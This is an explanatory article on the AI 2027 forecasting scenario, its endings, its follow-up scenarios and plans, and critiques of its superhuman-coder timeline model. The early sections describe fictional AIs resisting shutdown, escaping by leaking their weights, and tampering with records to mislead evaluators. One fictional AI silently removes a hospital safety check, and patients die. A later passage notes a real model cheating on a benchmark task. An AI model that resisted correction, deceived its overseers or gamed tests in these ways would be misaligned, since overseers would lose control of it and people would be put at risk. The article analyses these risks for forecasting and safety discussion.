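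OpenBrain also doesn't keep its models reasoning in English for long. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, and humans can't read its reasoning. Safer-2 can read it, and OpenBrain relies on Safer-2 to check Safer-3. Safer-3 then helps make Safer-4. So humans need to be able to read the models' reasoning only until they have built one trustworthy AI, and after that each AI checks the next. If Safer-2 were subtly misaligned, every later model could be too.

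The authors weren't certain that companies would adopt neuralese. Neuralese makes training less efficient, because a model learning from ordinary text can practise predicting every word of a sentence at once, but with neuralese it has to go through them one at a time. They expected the benefits to outweigh this inefficiency by April 2027. *AI 2027* says the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate AI research still thought in mostly honest English.

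### Doubts about the endings

Harms, speaking personally and not for MIRI, admired the scenario and told many people to read it. But Harms considered the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and thought the slowdown ending contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

The best of these objections concerns Agent-4's behaviour before the vote. AI 2027 says that Agent-4 has no reason to escape from its datacentre, because OpenBrain will go on trusting it with more and more work as long as it seems aligned. Harms answered that Agent-4 would have read AI 2027 and so would know that a committee might shut it down. It would prepare by getting control of its own machines and arranging for something bad to happen if anyone switched it off. After a scandal it could campaign for legal personhood, and countries such as India or Russia might gladly take it in.

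In January 2026, Kokotajlo conceded that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", when realistically it would find some way to resist. The concession is serious because everything good in that ending depends on OpenBrain being able to shut down Agent-4 and start again with a weaker model.

Harms's other objections are judgements about people and politics. Political leaders are used to managing humans, so Harms thought they would probably respond to a misaligned AI by asking for better oversight, without seeing that they needed a fundamentally different kind of mind. If one country rolled back its best model, the other would overtake it. If both paused, enthusiasts would take the models abroad and start new projects there. Harms thought that only a global moratorium was likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. Harms also found it hard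 to believe that a government with this much control over AI would allow a fair election in 2028. AI 2027 concedes much of this by describing a slowdown that involves good luck and virtuous winners.

Other readers feared that a vivid story about an arms race would help to cause one. Harms agreed that people mustn't assume that countries have to race or can't make binding agreements, but thought forecasters should describe the future they expect. Harms also thought documents like AI 2027 could help people understand why racing is a bad strategy, and that if everyone understood this, they might abandon it. AI 2027 likewise says that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation".

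The plot makes racing look dangerous. China wants a slowdown in both endings and fails to get one, and in the race ending everyone dies as a result. But in both endings, the only treaties anyone signs are ones that AIs arranged for their own purposes. A reader could easily conclude that humans can't negotiate a slowdown themselves.

The slowdown ending also leaves enormous power with very few people. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and by 2028 it controls an AI that could run the country. AI 2027 raises this problem but doesn't resolve it. Members who favour democracy might alert the press or Congress, and control might then spread to Congress and eventually the public. Or some members might purge the rest and hold on to power indefinitely, perhaps behind a democratic façade, because they are ambitious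 or because they fear what a superintelligent investigator would find in their past. AI 2027 calls both outcomes plausible and predicts that the struggle would be more or less over in 2028, long before the public knew who had won.

One proposal for avoiding this is to give ordinary people AIs that run on their own machines and are loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in the race ending, humanity never works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so handing out more AIs wouldn't help. He added that if some academics or small companies did solve the problem in 2028, it would be too late. His reply is weaker for the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain does know how to make AIs loyal and the problem is that so few people decide whom they serve.

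### Several companies, and an AI that fights back

Kokotajlo admitted the flaw in a discussion that accompanied AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Steven Veld wrote this new scenario on a research training programme, with help from the team. He kept the dates of AI 2027 and made two main changes. OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

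In this version, companies rush their AIs to market to pay for the race. A NeuroMorph model speeds up a hospital's software by removing a safety check, and four intensive care patients die. The logs show that the AI had identified the danger and didn't mention it. Because of the deaths, the public and the government take the leaked memo about Agent-4 more seriously when it appears in October 2027.

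By then Agent-4 has made plans. It handles security at OpenBrain, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and in China that copy forms an alliance with DeepCent's own misaligned AI. The White House orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and reaches the right conclusion, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and leaves the human experts unsure. The President has Agent-4 shut down anyway, but by this time it has other copies. In November it puts its weights on the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen begin using it.

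An Iranian drone attack on an Elaris datacentre in December brings the world close to war. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chances of taking over at only 10%, so they bargain instead. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 and the White House accept. The accompanying public treaty shuts down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months.

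In AI 2027, everything depends on one vote about one AI. In Veld's story, the President makes the right decision, but it isn't enough because Agent-4 has already escaped. Having several companies intensifies the race, but it also makes it more likely that at least one will succeed at alignment, and it lets the public see what the AIs can do. Elara-3 is also a problem for Alexander's view of neuralese, because it thinks in neuralese and is still aligned. Elaris refused to use neuralese until better tools for looking inside models made it seem safe. Veld admitted to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is partly why Elaris succeeds.

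Kokotajlo found the sudden upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises.

### Plan A

When the team published AI 2027, they promised to follow it with their own policy recommendations. They published these fifteen months later, on 9 July 2026, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that they described as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040.

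The byline for Plan A on the AI Futures Project's blog lists Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean, Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead, but not Alexander. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander wrote that the scenario includes some of his writing, though less than AI 2027 did, and called the difference one "of degree rather than kind". He is not listed as a co-author partly because he contributed less and partly so that he could discuss the plan freely with less trouble for the team. In an earlier draft he called the plan's middle course between too fast and too slow the "Golden Path", but "the more dignified team members" removed the name.

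The plan rests on four principles, which Kokotajlo explained in the Rodriguez interview:

- Governments ban rapid intelligence explosions, so that AI improves every year at something closer to its historical pace.
- AI companies publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research datacentres, although customers' conversations stay private.
- Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single project has overwhelming power.
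- If the agreement collapses, the two sides destroy the computing power they have added since signing it.

The plan doesn't require America and China to trust each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones through sales records, and move them to datacentres that the other side can inspect. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of chips. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them, which is one reason the plan can't last for ever.

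Both countries raise the permitted level of AI together, and in the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as good as the best human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded datacentres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Because nobody is racing, nobody is under pressure to adopt unreadable reasoning, and overseers can keep reading the AIs' thoughts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment. In the story this takes until 2040, but the pause can continue as long as the problem remains unsolved.

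Even with this slowdown, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and everyone lives on a citizen's dividend. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", whereas the slowdown ending of AI 2027 had gained about four months.

Alexander now described the likely outcomes in AI 2027 as "oligarchy or extinction", which is harsher than anything in the slowdown ending itself. Plan A is meant to avoid both. It assumes that America makes only good decisions, which AI 2027 did not assume. Other countries still behave as the team thinks they really would, including trying to cheat. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thought it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. On these figures, the chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids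 catastrophe is about 4–17%.

The plan could also make matters worse if the agreement broke down after some years. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than one today, because there would be far more computing power. Someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely loses little by taking this risk, but someone who puts it at 10% and expects a shortage of computing power to prevent an intelligence explosion could lose a lot.

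The team's answer is the fourth principle. Each side might hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Or they might build new datacentres in third countries, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Whether a government would give its rival this power in the middle of a crisis is at least as uncertain as anything in the slowdown ending.

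A commenter on the team's announcement raised another political difficulty. If politicians came to believe in superintelligence, they might take over the AI companies, which would be popular and arguably legal under American law. AI 2027 had included something close to this when the President used the Defense Production Act. The commenter doubted that a government could make such a deal with China and still leave the technology in private hands.

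Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. He told Rodriguez that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so he expects that an American slowdown would slow China too.

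## Calculating a date for superhuman coding

Both endings of AI 2027 depend on OpenBrain having a superhuman coder in March 2027. The timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), uses two simulations to estimate when a real company might have one. Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own estimates.

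The supplement defines a superhuman coder more strictly than the story does. A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers would run 15,000 agents. The agents must be able to write the code for an experiment in any researcher's field, but they don't have to judge which experiments are worth running.

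One simulation extends METR's time-horizon trend until AIs can do long enough tasks. The other starts from a benchmark of AI research engineering and adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out. Both assume that no war, pandemic, deliberate slowdown or serious supply problem interferes.

### How long a horizon is long enough?

In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks. The first simulation, called time-horizon extension, projects this figure forward to the level a superhuman coder needs. It then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about five weeks because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

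Lifland put the required horizon at ten years and Jurkovic at six weeks. Lifland thought an AI that could fairly consistently do six months of real work could probably automate large coding projects. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work. The people whose times set METR's scale were also new to the code, and were competent rather than the best. On problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times longer than people who already knew the code. Lifland therefore raised six months of real work to ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

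Jurkovic drew the opposite conclusion from the same people. Scored the way METR scores AIs, they had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so he thought an AI might overtake humans at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached a year. His interval ran from 16 to 4,000 hours of work. *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the notes to Jurkovic and Lifland's code, counts a year as 2,000 hours, so Lifland's threshold is 20,000 hours and Jurkovic's is about 250.

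The growth rate was also partly a matter of judgment. METR's horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the faster rate was based on few data points. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of coding problems, the doubling time was 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9.

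At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, getting from 15 minutes to 250 hours takes ten doublings, or 45 months. Getting to 20,000 hours takes just over sixteen, or 73 months. Starting from April 2025, AI would reach Jurkovic's figure in early 2029 and Lifland's in mid-2031. Two further assumptions bring these dates forward to 2027.

### The superexponential curve

The first is that each doubling may take less time than the last. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

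One argument for an accelerating trend was that progress had been faster since 2024, though METR itself said this was hard to distinguish from noise. The other argument was about skills. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an AI Futures Project blog post that Alexander wrote or co-wrote, argues that going from one year to 100,000 years should need fewer new skills than going from one second to one day, even though each step multiplies the horizon by roughly 100,000. Somebody who can run a year-long project already knows how to plan, divide up the work and regroup when a plan fails. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years, one stage at a time, without needing a separate skill for twenty-year projects.

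This is plausible for people but might not carry over to AIs. Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out that AIs had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than humans do when solving tasks. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that he had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but wasn't sure there was much empirical support and knew that others disagreed, so he gave the two possibilities equal weight.

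In the simulation, superexponential growth means that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The supplement describes this rule in words, and the curve follows from it. Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and *a* the fraction by which each one shortens. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − a), then T₀(1 − a)², and so on. The first n of them form a geometric series, which adds up to

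t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Solving this for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a)

The horizon is the starting horizon H₀ multiplied by 2ⁿ, which can be written as

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

With H₀ at 15 minutes, T₀ at 4.5 months and *a* at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.58 and the formula becomes 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), with t in months.

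| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about 5 working years) |
| 42 | 161 hours | 13.7 million hours (about 6,800 working years) |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

For the first year the two curves are hard to tell apart. After three years the exponential curve gives an AI that can do a week and a half of work, and the superexponential curve gives one that can do five years of it. The superexponential curve reaches infinity at T₀/a, or 45 months, because its endless series of ever-shorter doublings takes that long in total. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length. The date when the curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon, a property that critics later attacked.

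Superexponential growth also makes the disagreement about thresholds matter much less. Under exponential growth, Lifland's threshold takes 28 months longer to reach than Jurkovic's. Under superexponential growth, Lifland's takes 37 months and Jurkovic's 29, and even a threshold of 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's range, would take only four months more than Lifland's 37. If growth slows instead, with each doubling taking 10% longer than the last, Jurkovic's threshold takes about six years and Lifland's about fourteen.

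The 10% matters much more than the threshold. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, an AI would need 51 months instead of 37 to reach ten years. The supplement gives no calculation for the 10%, and the April 2025 simulation used that one value in every superexponential run.

### Adding the research speed-up

The second assumption is that AIs will speed up the research that improves them. The simulation applies this assumption to all three kinds of growth, separately from the shape of the curve. The months calculated so far measure progress at the 2024 pace, and the simulation converts them into calendar time.

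To do this it needs two speed-ups, one for the start and one for the day the superhuman coder arrives. Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants were already making algorithmic progress 3–30% faster, which gives a starting speed-up of about 1.1. For a superhuman coder, Lifland's median was 8.5, with an interval from 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's was 5.5, with an interval from 2 to 20. Between the two points, the code raises the speed-up by a constant percentage for each unit of progress:

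v = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^(p/P)

Here m₀ is the starting speed-up, m₁ is the final one, p is the progress made so far and P is the total needed. Only algorithms, which account for half of AI progress, get this speed-up, so the overall rate of progress is (v + 1)/2.

The code moves forward one day at a time. Suppose that the superhuman coder is 60 months away at the 2024 pace, or about 1,800 days. With Lifland's figures, v is 1.1 on the first day and the overall rate is 1.05, so one calendar day brings 1.05 days of progress, about 0.06% of the distance. That raises v to 1.1013, so the second day brings 1.0507 days of progress. These small increases compound. Halfway to the goal, v is 3.06 and each calendar day brings about two days of progress. By the end, v is 8.5 and each day brings almost five. The 60 months of progress takes about 31 calendar months.

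The April 2025 code worked this way, but Lifland later found a bug in the formula that made the speed-up rise faster than he had intended.

The simulation also assumes that if there is still no superhuman coder by about 2028, the number of human researchers will grow more slowly, and from 2029 computing power will grow at half its previous rate, because companies can't keep increasing their spending so quickly. This slowdown tends to push forecasts that pass 2028 much later.

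These pieces are enough to reconstruct roughly how the first method reached 2027. Lifland's median figures, plus four months for cost and speed, give 77 months of progress on the exponential curve and 41 on the superexponential curve. The research speed-up shortens these to about 41 and 21 calendar months. A superhuman coder then arrives in the summer of 2028 on the exponential curve and around the start of 2027 on the superexponential curve. The simulation's median with Lifland's inputs was August 2027, between these two dates.

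### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the second method, benchmarks and gaps. Time-horizon extension combines every difference between METR's tasks and real work into a single number, the required horizon. Benchmarks and gaps lists the differences and estimates each one separately.

It starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR designed, such as writing scripts to train a model or making code run faster. The tasks have continuous scores, so people and AIs can keep improving their answers. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could do well on it by luck and another because Claude reliably cheated at it.

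They called the benchmark saturated once an AI averages 1.5 and costs no more than a human. They thought the best human would score about 1.5 in eight hours, which is better than roughly 95% of the human attempts. They estimated the date by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Each forecaster then gave a range of dates informed by the curve, and the simulation uses these ranges rather than the curve's output directly. Jurkovic's 80% interval was August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch gave September 2025 to January 2031.

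An AI that saturates RE-Bench still isn't a superhuman coder. The authors expected it to do some tasks lasting hours with little help, but to need a lot of supervision on a real day's work. They defined seven further milestones, each harder than the one before, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace separate them. The figures are medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Gap | What the AI must now be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
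|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects, changing up to 10,000 lines of code | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests to check against | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
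| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run thirty times as many agents as engineers, thirty times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | | 43 | 33 | 75 |

The time-horizon row is a smaller version of the first method. Lifland thought an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of roughly two and a half hours. The middle of his range for the milestone was around 90 hours, which is five doublings longer. He expected each doubling to take about three months by then, so the median figures give a gap of about 15 months. His simulated median was 18 months.

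The other estimates are looser. For engineering complexity, Lifland estimated that bigger codebases added about two doublings, or six months. He halved this because no other part of the task was getting harder, then divided and multiplied by six to get a range. For feedback loops, he guessed at three factors, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine them, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right. He showed all of this working in the appendix, so readers can easily dispute the numbers and see how little data supported them.

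FutureSearch's forecasters expected the same gaps to take much longer to close. Their median for the feedback-loop gap was 18 months, while Jurkovic's was three. In METR's experiments, AI agents had checked their scores on RE-Bench 25 to 37 times an hour, whereas human experts checked about three times, so much of the agents' success came from making a change and checking the result. Real projects seldom provide such a score. FutureSearch also expected an AI in a real company to need a good memory and an understanding of what dozens of colleagues want, which changes over time and isn't written down.

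The research speed-up applies here too, but it starts a little higher in the code because an AI that saturates RE-Bench should already make algorithmic progress 5–60% faster than in 2024. With Lifland's figures, the speed-up reduces the gaps from 43 months to about 22 calendar months. Adding these to a saturation date in 2026 suggests that superhuman coding will arrive in 2028.

### Drawing from lognormal distributions

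Nobody knows any of these numbers precisely, so the simulation runs many times instead of adding up the medians. In each run it draws a value for each uncertain input and calculates a date, and the dates together make up the forecast.

Most of the inputs follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A lognormal quantity can't be negative, and it is as likely to be more than three times its median as less than a third of it. This suits a forecaster who thinks in multiples, as Lifland did when he divided and multiplied by six. The median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. For Lifland's feedback-loops gap, that is the square root of 0.8 × 45, or 6 months.

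The average of that same distribution is about 21 months, more than three times the median, because a few runs draw a gap lasting many years. The simulation also gives the draws for the different gaps a correlation of 0.7, because if one of these skills proves hard for AI to learn, the others probably will too. In some runs nearly everything is easy and the superhuman coder arrives within months, while in others nearly everything is hard. This is why the intervals in the results are wide and the medians fall later than the peaks.

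### Measurements and judgements

Few of the inputs were measurements. The 15-minute starting horizon came from METR, as did the doubling times of seven and three and a half months and the RE-Bench scores. The forecast also drew on a finding by the research organisation Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given score on various tests fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Even with these figures, Lifland's final estimate for the cost-and-speed gap ranged from about a month to four years.

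The forecasters supplied the rest by judgement:

- the horizon that a superhuman coder needs
- the weights on the three kinds of growth, and the 10% change per doubling
- how much AI speeds up research, now and when the superhuman coder arrives
- the date when AIs saturate RE-Bench
- the gaps for feedback loops, specialisation and anything the list had missed

Some numbers combined measurement and judgement. The 4.5-month doubling time is a judgement about how to weigh three measurements, and the estimate for engineering complexity adds a guess to a measured trend. The supplement says the forecasters had better data for time horizons and costs than for the other gaps, which they estimated "much less rigorously".

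Any forecast of a superhuman coder had to rely on judgement about how far away it was, because there was none to measure. The simulation could only show what the forecasters' judgements implied together. Running it thousands of times smooths the curve but adds no evidence about whether a 10% change per doubling is right.

### The published dates

The supplement gave these medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals.

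| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | No forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

The last row gives each forecaster's overall view after allowing for things the simulations leave out, and it is later than the simulations in every case. FutureSearch said in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that it had added about a year because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and the leading companies might stumble or prioritize other products over a superhuman coder. Lifland also thought the missing factors were more likely to slow progress than to speed it up.

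Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the required horizon by a factor of eighty, but both of their time-horizon forecasts had a median in 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be, because they used the same starting point, doubling time and superexponential curve, which makes the threshold matter less. FutureSearch's forecasters entered longer estimates into the gaps model that Lifland and Jurkovic also used, and their median was four years later than Lifland's and five years later than Jurkovic's.

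The supplement correctly says that every simulation had 2027 as one of its most likely years, although with Lifland's inputs the most likely year in time-horizon extension was 2026. His median of August 2027 meant a slightly better than even chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of that year. His overall median was 2030, so he considered the date in the story early but well within the range of what might happen.

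*Beyond The Last Horizon* says the team tried some other methods that also peaked in 2027, which was "nice and convenient", and named the scenario after that year, although they had chosen 2027 long before finishing the simulations. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced both simulations, put full automation of coding about three to five years later.

The superhuman coder appears in the story in March 2027, earlier than any median in the table. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* calculates what happens after that point. Its median for superintelligence was April 2028, four months after Agent-5 reaches that level in the race ending, and its 80% interval ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

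## Checking the timelines model: critiques and replies

Lifland and Jurkovic published the code for their simulations, so anyone who doubted the dates could change the inputs and rerun them. Two people did this thoroughly. Peter Johnson posted his results on the forum LessWrong within about five weeks of the launch. In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist called titotal published a critique almost as long as the supplement itself. He had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, and a video about it got millions of views.

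Titotal discussed only the timelines supplement. He asked Lifland to check a draft for errors, then called the model "bad" in the title of his critique. The team replied briefly in a comment, then at length in December in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They thanked him for finding several mistakes but rejected his verdict.

### Infinity from any starting point

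The superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months with the median inputs. Titotal pointed out that the starting horizon doesn't affect when this happens. Even if today's AIs could do only a nanosecond of work, and a superhuman coder needed a horizon of a trillion years, the curve would still reach that horizon before the end of 2029. After that the formula breaks down, giving a horizon with an imaginary part for 2030.

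A Reddit user, whom titotal credited, had already tried something similar. The user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and left everything else alone. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. The change adds almost 36 doublings, which would take more than thirteen years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the superexponential curve, they delay reaching a ten-year horizon by only eight months.

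The team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also raise the first doubling time. They think doublings get easier because AIs become more capable, so a less capable AI's horizon should double more slowly. In a milder example, with a starting horizon of one minute instead of 15, the April 2025 code reaches a ten-year horizon less than three months later. If the doublings also start out slower, and speed up to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes, the delay is 23 months.

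This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, because the team never meant the model to start there. It is less reassuring about ordinary measurement error, since METR's estimates have wide error bars but every run started at exactly 15 minutes. The team said that adding uncertainty here would make little difference. That is true of the superexponential runs, but only because their results barely depend on the starting value, which is what titotal was criticising.

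In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model breaks when it starts from a very short horizon. He would have switched off the acceleration until AIs could do tasks lasting at least a few minutes. He wasn't bothered that the model produces nonsense after the curve reaches infinity, since he thought a model of a singularity might as well fail there.

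The date in these runs therefore depends almost entirely on how long the first doubling takes and on the assumption that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. At 5%, the curve would reach infinity in 90 months, and at 15%, in 30. Titotal was right that the authors should have justified the 10% and given it a range.

### Running the model backwards

The formula for the research speed-up also applies to past years. Titotal ran it backwards with Jurkovic's inputs and got a speed of about 0.6 for 2022, where 1 is the speed without help from AI. This would mean that AI tools were slowing research down in 2022 and that progress had become about two thirds faster since then, although Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants were making algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. Titotal calculated that the formula gives 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if a superhuman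 coder speeds up research by just 17%.

The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant only the AI's contribution to grow exponentially, which is the speed-up minus one. With the symbols used earlier for the starting speed-up, the final one and the progress made, the formula should have been

v = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^(p/P)

The code left out the subtraction and the addition of 1. With Lifland's median figures, the two versions compare as follows.

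| Point on the path | Speed-up in the April 2025 code | Speed-up Lifland intended |
|---|---|---|
| Half the path's length before the start | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Start | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Halfway | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both versions start and end at the same speed, but the faulty one is much faster in between. It therefore predicted the superhuman coder about nine months too early, as Lifland and Jurkovic now acknowledge in the supplement. A commenter on the critique had suggested the same fix, keeping human progress constant and letting only the AI's part grow.

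Titotal also ran the time horizons backwards and found that the superexponential curve fitted METR's past measurements badly. With the bug fixed, it fits much better, while the exponential curve fits worse. The AI Futures Project admitted that it "got lucky", because nobody had tried this test before publication. If they had, they would have found the bug.

The improved fit only modestly supports the curve. METR's record combines three sets of tasks with different properties, and the team gives little weight to anything before GPT-3.5. There are no measurements of past research speed-ups, so the team compared the corrected formula with the guesses of six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo. The comparison shows that the formula now matches what the team believes about the past, a useful consistency that the April version lacked.

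### The benchmark curve

Titotal also found that the code for the benchmarks and gaps model never uses the S-shaped curve that the supplement fits to past RE-Bench scores. The simulation instead uses the forecasters' own ranges of dates for saturation, which are quite different. The curve's 80% interval ran from early 2026 to early 2027, but Jurkovic's range began months before the curve's and Lifland's ended almost four years after it.

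At first titotal accused the forecasters of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, but he withdrew the charge after finding them in a table. He still thought readers would assume that the curve had produced the dates. Lifland agreed that the text wasn't clear and added a sentence saying that the curve had informed the forecasts but was not their only source. He defended adjusting the curve's result by hand, saying that the forecasters knew things it left out, such as the lack of any new record score in early 2025. Such an adjustment is reasonable, but it means that the RE-Bench scores had little effect on the method's result.

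The curve's ceiling was also a problem, because nobody can tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. The authors assumed a ceiling of about 2. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit showed AIs already close to it. With a ceiling of 1.4, they would never reach the 1.5 that counts as saturation. Lifland replied that METR's own reference solutions score 1, so a fit that levels off at about 0.5 can't be right. Lifland's argument is the better one, although it also shows how much of the curve came from his judgement.

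The method was also inconsistent because it cut the doubling time from 4.5 months to about three when RE-Bench was saturated, even in the exponential runs, where doubling times are supposed to stay constant. The authors accepted this criticism. They said the RE-Bench step was largely the result of a lack of time, and they left it out of their next model.

Zvi was more worried about the thresholds. In the first method, Lifland required a horizon of ten years, about eighty times Jurkovic's six weeks, yet in the second they gave the same range, 8 to 1,000 hours, for the first milestone after RE-Bench. Much of this discrepancy arises because Lifland's ten years included a large allowance for METR's testers being new to the code. The second method measures horizons against top experts, so it doesn't need the allowance, and without it his requirement was six months, about four times Jurkovic's.

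Zvi agreed with titotal that the later gaps were mostly guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet. He would have used them to inform his intuition and left them out of the final calculation.

### Six curves through the same data

METR had measured the horizons of only eleven models. Titotal drew six defensible curves from these measurements and calculated when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required.

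| Curve | Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast superexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential | Jurkovic's inputs, with the research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New exponential | The pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | A simple curve that speeds up slowly | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
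| Long-run exponential | The trend since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve | Progress stops at a horizon of ten hours | Never | Never |

He endorsed none of them. Some of the curves ignore inconvenient measurements, and he wanted to show how easily a forecaster could find a reason to do so. But even curves that fit all the data can give completely different forecasts. He fitted a superexponential curve and the gently accelerating one to the same eleven points, with three adjustable numbers each, and could hardly see a difference in how well they fit. By 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

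The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on its own blog. Zvi thought forecasts are needed because several curves fit the data and somebody has to decide how likely each one is. This is fair, but a forecaster who chooses between curves that fit equally well is relying on something other than the data. AI 2027 had assigned a probability of about 40–45% to one particular superexponential curve and needed to justify that number.

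In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that new models were continuing the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The new measurements count against the long-run exponential and show that the fastest curve was too fast, but steady growth at the new pace and gentle acceleration are both still possible. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still forecast when coding would be fully automated, but no longer relied on time horizons alone.

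### The public graph

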